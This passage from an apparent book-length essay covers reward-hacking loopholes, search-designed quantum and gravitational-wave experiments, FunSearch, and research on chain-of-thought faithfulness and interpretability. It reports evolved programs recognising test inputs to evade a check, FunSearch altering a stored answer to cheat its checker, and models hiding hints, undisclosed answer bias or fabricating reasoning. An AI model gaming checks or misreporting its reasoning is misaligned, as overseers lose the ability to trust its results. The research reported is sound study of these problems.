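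The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two agents apart. They suspect that the agents had come to move differently, so the adversary could identify each one from the robot's position, and that the antagonist may have learned to return to positions the adversary would recognise. One could test this by starting the protagonist in positions typical of the antagonist and measuring whether the forces weaken.

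Evolved hardware can also be hard to explain. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two signals of different frequency, then disabled the parts not connected to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attributed this to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which only partly explains the result.

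### Foreseeable in kind but not in instance

The people in these stories already knew that reward hacking was a general danger. In 1960, Wiener described a bottle factory ruined by its productivity target. Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on the general problem earlier in the same year that he and Jack Clark wrote the CoastRunners post. Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced developers now expect a reward function to have loopholes.

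Agents can be expected to exploit loopholes because a training procedure compares behaviours only by their reward. It will settle on the intended behaviour only if nothing else it can find scores higher. Designers can check the alternatives they think of, but a simulator allows far more. Suppose a task has 1,000 features, such as reappearing targets or gaps in a wall, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of allowing an exploit. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, even though a designer who examines any single feature would be right to think it is probably harmless.

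Designers can often make a stronger forecast than "there will be some loophole" by studying old cases. After CoastRunners, anyone designing a reward could have asked whether an agent might earn the same points twice. Asking this would have exposed the problem with StarCraft's shields, which became known more than two years later.

Designers do not always draw on published examples. In 2024, Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to move in as many different ways as possible, including without its feet ever touching the ground. They assumed it couldn't move that way, but once they stopped ending the trial whenever the robot fell, it slid along on its hips. Lehman and colleagues had already described a six-legged robot whose designers made the same assumption, until it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A reader of that example could have predicted something very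 close to what Batra's robot did.

### Would a careful designer have seen each loophole?

Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias can make loopholes look obvious, so the apparent obviousness of many of these is not reliable evidence of careless design. It is fairer to judge designers by what happened after they had found and closed one loophole, because by then they knew that the system would exploit mistakes and roughly where to look.

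Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so that a motionless tower would score zero. The scores of some tall creatures then rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and somersaulted, which lifted the lowest block high into the air without a jump.

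Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while but then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves during the test.

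Ofria made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could copy itself faster afterwards. This trick worked without the programs recognising the test, so the first loophole would not have led Ofria to the second. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent.

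William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to use an algorithm to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' well-tested energy model had failed to rule out. They corrected the model, but the algorithm then broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In a game of hide-and-seek, walls stopped the hiders from running away. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

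These cases refute the claim that a careful designer would have foreseen every loophole, unless "careful" just means that nothing went wrong. But some of the repairs were hasty. Krcah might well have thought of a tall pole that turns upside down if he had asked what sort of body would score best under his new rule. In several other cases, one repair was enough. For example, an agent playing Pokémon was rewarded for seeing new images and stayed to watch animated flowers and water, until its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new. A first repair that works rarely makes a good follow-up story, so the collections probably exaggerate how often a second loophole follows.

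A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the 1980s arcade game Q*bert on an Atari. The algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept coming, raising the record for such programs from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Players had missed the bug for decades, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it.

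Designers can find loopholes by training agents and watching them, but only loopholes those agents can reach. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same NetHack environment without discovering the hallucination trick, so testing the Oracle task with them would not have revealed the problem. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found the trick because the language model's guidance led it to explore more of the game.

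## Quantum experiments and programs designed by search

Agents can exploit loopholes because their designers believed something false about a simulator or a reward. Designers can also be wrong about physics or mathematics, and a search that contradicts one of those false beliefs may make a discovery. This happened to the physicist Mario Krenn at the University of Vienna with Melvin, a program he wrote to design experiments with light.

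### The limit of nine dimensions

Photons, the particles of light, are entangled when they share a single quantum state, so that measuring one determines the result of measuring the other. Krenn explains the dimension of entanglement with colours. Two photons entangled in two dimensions might both be red or both be green, and in three dimensions they could also both be blue. His experiments used the twist of the light wave, called orbital angular momentum, instead of colour.

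In late 2013 his group spent weeks at blackboards trying to design an experiment to entangle three photons in three dimensions. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that they failed every time, and that Krenn's program then found a design within a few hours.

Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, describe how Melvin works:

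1. It starts with two crystals that turn laser light into pairs of photons, and places parts such as beam splitters and holograms at random in six light paths.
2. It calculates the quantum state that this arrangement would produce.
3. If the state meets the researchers' criteria, it removes any unnecessary parts and reports the design.
4. It can add a useful arrangement to its toolbox and use it later as a single part.

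There were about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. In 150 hours, Melvin found designs for 51 kinds of entangled state. In a second set of tasks, the program failed to find two of the four target designs in 250 hours when it ran without the fourth step. With that step, it found all four within eight hours in each of ten runs.

Each crystal could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, so Krenn expected the two pairs together to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program Melvin found a design with 10, and Krenn first thought it had a bug. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that about 50,000 processor-hours of searching produced 21 types of entanglement, only one of which exceeded nine dimensions. The researchers had asked for any strongly entangled state instead of a particular one, so the program could find something they had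 not thought of.

### Where the tenth dimension came from

The limit of nine assumes that each crystal makes one pair of photons, and the two pairs can then combine in nine ways. Sometimes one crystal makes two pairs and the other makes none. Two pairs from the same crystal can combine in six ways (three with matching colours and three with different ones), so the two crystals together add 12 possibilities.

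Melvin had arranged the light paths so that no one could tell from the detected photons which crystals had produced them. Possibilities that cannot be distinguished combine in one quantum state, called a superposition. This gave Melvin more than nine combinations to work with, and its design entangled one photon with two others in ten dimensions. The fourth photon only signalled that the other three were ready.

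*Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) gives a much simpler example of the same idea. Four crystals send photons into four paths, and wherever two crystals feed the same path, their photons overlap exactly. The crystals differ in the polarisation of their photons (the direction in which the light wave vibrates).

| Crystal | Polarisation of its photons | Paths it feeds |
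|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizontal | a and c |
| 2 | Horizontal | b and d |
| 3 | Vertical | a and b |
| 4 | Vertical | c and d |

The laser is weak enough that the crystals rarely make more than two pairs at once, and the experimenters keep only the runs in which every path delivers one photon. Only crystals 1 and 2 together, or crystals 3 and 4 together, fill all four paths. Crystals 1 and 3, for instance, put two photons in path a and none in path d. The four photons are therefore all horizontal or all vertical, and nothing shows which pair of crystals made them. So they are entangled, although no crystal produced an entangled pair.

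The researchers reached this explanation by running further searches, not by studying the original design. Once they suspected that overlapping paths were responsible, they let Melvin overlap them explicitly and removed other parts, including the beam splitters. It still found highly entangled states. They then restricted it to polarisation, which has only two dimensions, and it found a design again. They understood the basic idea only after that result. Each restriction also tested whether the missing parts were essential, because the search would have failed if they were.

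They could then design new experiments by hand. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles have not shown that they can do as much with its concepts. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues reported a laboratory version in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019). In 2021 a team led by Lan-Tian Feng tested another consequence of the idea, that interference can make all four detectors click together or stop them from doing so. The team put four photon-pair sources on a chip and collected data for more than 16 hours.

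### Who could have foreseen it

Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel had overlapped the paths of photons from two crystals in 1991. Krenn did not know about their experiment. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* says that the technique was unknown to "the authors" before Melvin found it. This can't be quite right about Anton Zeilinger, a co-author and Krenn's former doctoral adviser. He had published a closely related experiment in 1994 and co-wrote a 2014 article that applied the idea to imaging.

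Other parts of the answer were also familiar. Physicists already made entangled pairs by placing two crystals one behind the other, which *Entanglement by Path Identity* describes as the simplest special case of the new technique. The group also knew that one crystal could make both pairs. The 2015 article explains that 50 of Melvin's 51 designs leave one path unmixed, which removes exactly the events in which this happens. Melvin's simulator therefore had to include this effect, which Krenn's estimate of nine left out.

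Whether the design was foreseeable depends on whom we ask. A student who counted one pair per crystal would have said nine, as Krenn did. An expert on Mandel's experiment might well have questioned that number if asked. The combination was much less foreseeable than its ingredients. Nobody seems to have applied the technique to complex entanglement in the intervening 25 years. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum physicist at the University of Toronto who did not work on Melvin, told Scientific American that to his knowledge no human had dreamed up this generalisation, and that perhaps none ever would have.

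It's unclear how long the explanation took. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that he set the task in March 2014, found the result a week later and understood it after a few days of discussion with Zeilinger. According to Scientific American, he was puzzling over the printouts in a Vienna café in early 2016. The 2015 article already contains a ten-dimensional design, but explains only that the program shifted the light from the two crystals and combined it in a nontrivial way. It mentions Mandel's effect separately, as something a future version of the program could investigate. The full explanation therefore probably came in stages, and the "few days" may be the part Krenn remembers best.

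### From crystals to graphs

Krenn's group next noticed that these experiments correspond to graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Each dot is a light path, and each line is a crystal that feeds the two paths it joins. A run that delivers one photon to every path corresponds to a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once, called a perfect matching.

The researchers found the clue when they counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. Krenn looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. They matched the number of ways to divide all the lines between 2, 4, 6 or 8 dots into perfect matchings, which are sets of lines that touch each dot exactly once. Four dots have six lines, which can be divided in only one way, into three perfect matchings of two lines each. Eight dots have 28 lines, which can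 be divided in 6,240 ways.

The graphs are also useful for checking the group's own generalisations, since people can evidently understand a machine's idea well enough to use it and still extend it too far. The 2016 version of *Entanglement by Path Identity* proposes to entangle six photons in five dimensions with 15 crystals in five layers. The three crystals in each layer fill all six paths, and the photons from each layer carry a different label. But six dots have 15 perfect matchings, and the layers account for only five. In the other ten, three crystals from three different layers fill the paths, such as those that feed a and b, c and e, and d and f. Every path still delivers one photon, so the experimenters cannot discard these runs, and the state is not the one they wanted. The four-photon version works because four dots have only three perfect matchings, one for each layer.

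Krenn's group has since used graphs to run the searches. Its program Theseus deletes lines from a graph until removing any more would destroy the desired state. The researchers could take days or weeks to understand a design from Melvin, but they understand those from Theseus almost immediately. They had also become more experienced by then, which may account for some of the difference.

Krenn's experience with these programs did not make their designs predictable to him. His student Sören Arlt used another of them, PyTheus, to search for the best way to perform entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed the standard method in 1993. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that PyTheus found a simpler design that looked nothing like the standard one, and that Krenn was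 again convinced there must be a mistake. The design used an idea from a separate field, multiphoton interference. A mathematical analysis confirmed the design, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University showed that it works in the laboratory.

### Programs that build cap sets

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for short computer programs. It became known for a problem about cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. Every coordinate in the grid is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different.

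On a 3-by-3 grid, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Any fifth point would complete a line. For example, (2,2) lines up with (0,0) and (1,1). Four is the maximum here, but the grid triples in size with each added dimension, and nobody knows the maximum in large dimensions.

In FunSearch, a language model writes a function that gives every point a priority, instead of proposing the points directly. A fixed program uses the priorities to build a set, and an automatic checker tests the set. The language model then modifies the more successful functions.

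A made-up function shows why this form is helpful. Suppose it subtracts one from a point's priority for each coordinate equal to 2, and the fixed program takes points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. On the 3-by-3 grid, the program takes the four points above and skips the rest. In three dimensions, the same function gives eight points, one fewer than the maximum. It is easy to see why no three of the chosen points ever form a line. Their coordinates are all 0 or 1, so three points can't have three different values in any coordinate. A list of the eight points would be just as correct, but a reader would have to work out the rule, and the list would be no use in four dimensions.

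FunSearch's developers did not know whether large cap sets had short descriptions of this kind. Alex Novikov, one of them, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected so much success, because its language models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

The researchers also learned from code that FunSearch produced while searching for "admissible sets", which mathematicians can use to build large cap sets. One of its best functions used a coordinate's position i only through i mod 4, the remainder when i is divided by 4, and compared only coordinates whose positions differed by a multiple of 4. If a point has 12 coordinates, numbered 0 to 11, then 0, 4 and 8 form one group, 1, 5 and 9 another, and so on. Rotating the three values within a group does not change the point's priority.

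The researchers found that the admissible set itself had this symmetry. They guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and restricted FunSearch to those. This made the search much smaller, because the 531,441 (3¹²) possible points with 12 coordinates fall into only 14,641 families whose members are rotations of one another, and a symmetric set must include or exclude each family as a whole. FunSearch soon found much larger admissible sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on the size of cap sets.

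Their reading of the code thus passed a test, because they used it to predict where better sets would be and then found them there. But it is still incomplete. Although the program is readable, nobody has explained why symmetric sets should be so large, and there is no obvious reason why the function subtracts 6.3 for one pattern of coordinates and 2.2 for another.

The automatic checker matters as much as readability. Novikov said that FunSearch found ways to cheat, and that it once located the correct answer stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. A team that trusted only the score might have mistaken this for a mathematical discovery and tried to explain it.

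### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by sending laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to look for better detector designs.

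Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, and adjusts properties such as how much light each mirror lets through. A 5-by-5 grid has up to 463 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent is the same as removing it, so the program can change the layout of the detector in small steps. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Sensitivity stayed nearly level for long periods and then jumped when the program found a new strategy, so the researchers could not have used the trend to forecast the next one.

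To make the comparison fair, the researchers also optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. Urania's designs still did better. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive at the relevant frequencies. It could therefore detect these events 4.1 times as far away, covering about 69 times the volume of space.

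*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* reports 50 designs that beat the improved Voyager, but its breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. It simplifies three and explains them in detail, leaving 47 or 56 without a comparable explanation, though some of these are partly understood. The vast majority of the designs the researchers investigated share an unusual L-shaped core, in which two lasers feed the arms separately. In 2025 the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light wrote in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of the program's tricks were "still completely alien" to the researchers.

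The raw designs were too complicated to read. To simplify them, the team set each mirror or beam splitter to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if the detector stayed about as sensitive. They removed unnecessary spaces in the same way, and replaced some groups of mirrors with a single mirror with the same effect.

Even after this, according to Quanta Magazine, the team took months to understand a design that added a three-kilometre ring for the light to pass through on its way out. Rana Adhikari, the team's LIGO specialist, said he would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team eventually realised that the design probably reduced quantum noise with a method that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

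The researchers could test such explanations in the simulator. They thought that their design for detecting supernovae amplified the signal through the pressure of light on mirrors with very little mass. When they gave every mirror infinite mass, so that light could not move it, the signal became about a thousand times weaker, while the noise fell only a little. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the change removed the proposed cause and kept the rest of the design the same.

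However, the readable version of the neutron-star design is only half as sensitive as the original, so the explanation may leave out whatever made the original more sensitive. The simplified designs also turned out to have unacceptable noise from heat in the mirror coatings, so the team optimised them again with longer minimum distances between mirrors. In another case, when the researchers scored designs at too few frequencies, the program placed narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

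A correct explanation of a simulated detector does not show that the detector would work if built. Caltech Experimental Gravity's page *Generative Optical Design*, by Adhikari's group, says that no one has built any of the designs. It also lists noise sources the search left out, such as heat in the mirrors' suspensions, and says that including them could favour different layouts.

### Why some designs were easier to explain

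Familiar parts made the designs easier to explain, since a physicist can say what a beam splitter does but not what a single weight in AlphaGo's network does. But the form of the result seems to matter more, because Urania also used familiar parts and most of its designs remain unexplained. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* points out that Melvin chooses among separate parts, so the states it produces usually have few terms and simple fractions as probabilities, and a person can often see the principle. Urania's designs instead depend on the precise values of many numbers at once.

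With the optics simulators, researchers could remove one part of an experiment and calculate the effect. Go players can similarly move a stone and get a new evaluation from KataGo, but that evaluation comes from another neural network, which may be wrong. The optics simulators calculate from well-tested physics, and FunSearch's checker can establish for certain whether a set contains a line.

All of these are domain explanations. The trace explanation for Melvin's ten-dimensional design is that the program tried an enormous number of arrangements, many of them random, and this one met the criteria. That explanation is complete but nearly useless. Researchers could ignore how the program found the design because the design itself contained everything they needed to explain why it worked.

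The researchers also needed to know the right physics to understand the designs. Melvin's design made sense once Krenn learned of Mandel's experiment, Urania's ring once the team recalled the Russian theory, and PyTheus's design once someone recognised multiphoton interference. The designs that are still unexplained may use principles that nobody has described, or they may equally use old ones that the right specialist would recognise. Each design takes several months of work, so finding out could take a long time.

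## Language models: written reasoning and internal computation

Physicists had to work out for themselves why the designs from Krenn's programs worked. Unlike AlphaGo, Libratus and AlphaZero, a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a page of reasoning before it answers. If that page accurately described how the model reached its answer, developers could read it to explain a new strategy, and might learn of the strategy before the model carried it out.

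### What the written steps do

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. One pass allows only a limited number of steps in sequence, so a long calculation may not fit. The model can split the calculation across passes by writing down intermediate results, which later passes can use. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two.

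A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before giving its final answer. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit of writing at length before answering, and they reward the model mainly for correct final answers.

The model therefore does part of its calculation in the text, which could serve as a trace explanation supplied by the model itself. But rewarding right answers does not directly train the model to write down everything that influenced it. Many researchers trust the text anyway. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that build chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treat them as a way of interpreting the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

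Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. Researchers can test it by altering the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted a step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. These tests can't reveal an influence that the text leaves out.

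### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. If a model chose that option only when it had the hint, the hint had presumably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

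Three of the six kinds of hint were an answer suggested by the user, an answer the model seemed to have given already, and a black square marking the right option in a series of examples. The other three put the answer in data attached to the question, in leaked grading code, or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

The models' written reasoning usually left out the hint. *Lie to Me* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have thought the model had reached its answer by working on the question.

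Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the team corrected for this. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to the two remaining options six times in total. If chance switches are spread evenly across the three options, about three of the 30 had nothing to do with the hint. The correction is less reliable when the hinted option is the correct one, because a model that tries again may well find the right answer without the hint.

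*Lie to Me* repeated this kind of test in 41,832 runs on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Omission is therefore common, but a developer can't assume that one model's rate will hold for the next.

A model can also acknowledge a hint and still reason badly. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. One model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by a roughly constant factor. A factor of 4, for example, would raise a probability of 20% to 50%, and one of 80% to 94%. The effect persisted even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source.

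Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. A researcher can ask whether one river is longer than another, then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, can't have based both answers on the rivers' lengths. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was as high as 13% for one commercial model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

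These figures are compatible with the 25% and 39% because Anthropic's researchers counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas most ordinary questions contain nothing for the model to omit. But details in ordinary conversations can influence answers too. Owain Evans, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), described asking Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it did not disclose the bias.

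### When a task cannot be done without writing

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, because the hint takes no working out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that researchers should treat the chain of thought as a scratchpad and expect it to be informative when the model needs a scratchpad.

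The researchers tested three models on hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers. They kept only problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then added clues, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a programmer's note gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also measured how likely the model was to work out each clue without writing out any reasoning.

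The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. In only three runs, the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned that it had a clue.

This is strong evidence for a limited claim. A model could pass if it wrote out the calculation, even if it said it had seen the calculation in a dream. Models were unreliable on the stricter test of whether they mentioned the clue, even when the clue was complex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use them.

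METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the first model's written reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. These rates would still produce many false alarms if clue use were rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

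Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had more room to write.

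The objection is right about the steps, but a reader may need to know about the omitted hint. If a doctor's AI assistant recommends a drug because the user seemed to want it, a correct account of the drug's chemistry does not explain the recommendation. Written reasoning seems to be good evidence of how a model carried out a task it could not do without writing, but much weaker evidence of why it favoured one answer.

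### Tracing the steps inside a model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the calculation directly. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in five stages:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept.
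2. They looked at the texts that activated a feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected each other and the next token. They drew the strongest links as a graph, which also marked where the substitute failed to match the original.
4. They grouped features with related meanings and worked out a likely sequence of steps.
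5. They suppressed or added features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

For example, when they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time.

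#### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, and these had activated the two candidate words. The "rabbit" features then affected the words leading up to the rhyme, for example by promoting "like", which helped set up a comparison that could end with "rabbit". This resembles the look-ahead that Jenner's team found in Leela's chess network, though here the model represented two possible endings.

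#### Adding 36 and 59

People learn at school to add the ones first, because they may have to carry a ten. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and in this case activates a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and in effect looks up a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

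The model then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to 92 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the estimate doesn't need to be exact, and the model doesn't need to carry a ten.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This would be a good domain explanation for a child, but it is wrong as a trace explanation because the model had not computed the sum that way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them through a separate process.

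The model gave this account after it had answered, so it had not used the text as a scratchpad. If it had written out the carrying first, later steps could have depended on that text. The example shows that a model can misdescribe its own calculation, but not that written reasoning is generally a pretence.

### Testing the traces

The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects of its interventions, so it could not adjust them to fit the results.

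| Prompt | Change inside the model | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | "California" features in place of "Texas" | Sacramento |
| Second line of the couplet | "Rabbit" features suppressed | A line ending in "habit" |
| Year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | "9 + 9" features in place of "6 + 9" | 1998 instead of 1995 |

In the last prompt, which doesn't look like a sum, the model was apparently adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. It used the same "6 + 9" feature as for 36 + 59. The researchers found this by looking through the texts that activated the feature.

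The researchers also tested the planning account on 25 other poems by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. In the couplet they tested, adding the features anywhere else had no effect.

Another test compared the traces with the model's written reasoning. The researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to lead to it. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed a real calculation, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

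These experiments pass the intervention test for a trace explanation, and the last one also passes a prediction test. But they confirm only the main steps. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method guarantees some internal effects, so changes in the model's output are the best evidence.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems. The method can't explain why the model attends to one part of a text over another, so the cosine trace shows how the model used the suggested answer but not why the model relied on it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a later collaboration in which researchers from five organisations reproduced and extended the method.

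People who label features by hand can also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that the main interpretability methods, including some that rely on interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives. The chess researchers partly did this by running their probes on untrained networks.

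### Features or neurons

Lindsey and colleagues had to build a substitute model because researchers had come to think that single neurons could not be interpreted. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts as combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second together mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Ten thousand neurons have about 50 million such pairs. Because no neuron means anything by itself, researchers trained other networks to find the combinations, which they called features.

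In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this was a mistake. Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that researchers used as a leading example of superposition, and now thinks they misread it. The image model's last layer was hard to read because of flaws in its architecture. When the model was given some ordinary improvements but kept the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

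Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. Many jobs that seem unrelated are extensions of an older one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

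Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so its seemingly unrelated responses have the same effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

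They also found that changing the model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already used neurons to trace and steer the steps from a city to its state to the state's capital. In another task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's grammar.

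The best test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts when the neuron will be active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave AI-written descriptions to a judge model, which could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random, and a description such as "responds to Colorado" is enough to rule out most of them. In a harder test, the team switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with predictions from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

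Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

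The case for studying neurons directly now looks strong, since it doesn't require researchers to first build an imperfect copy of the model. But being able to read a description of each neuron does not make the model's overall strategy readable. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect description that took one second to read, a person would need more than three days to read the descriptions for a single token. The designers of the poker program Claudico had the same problem with its stored strategy.

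### Models that describe another model's activity

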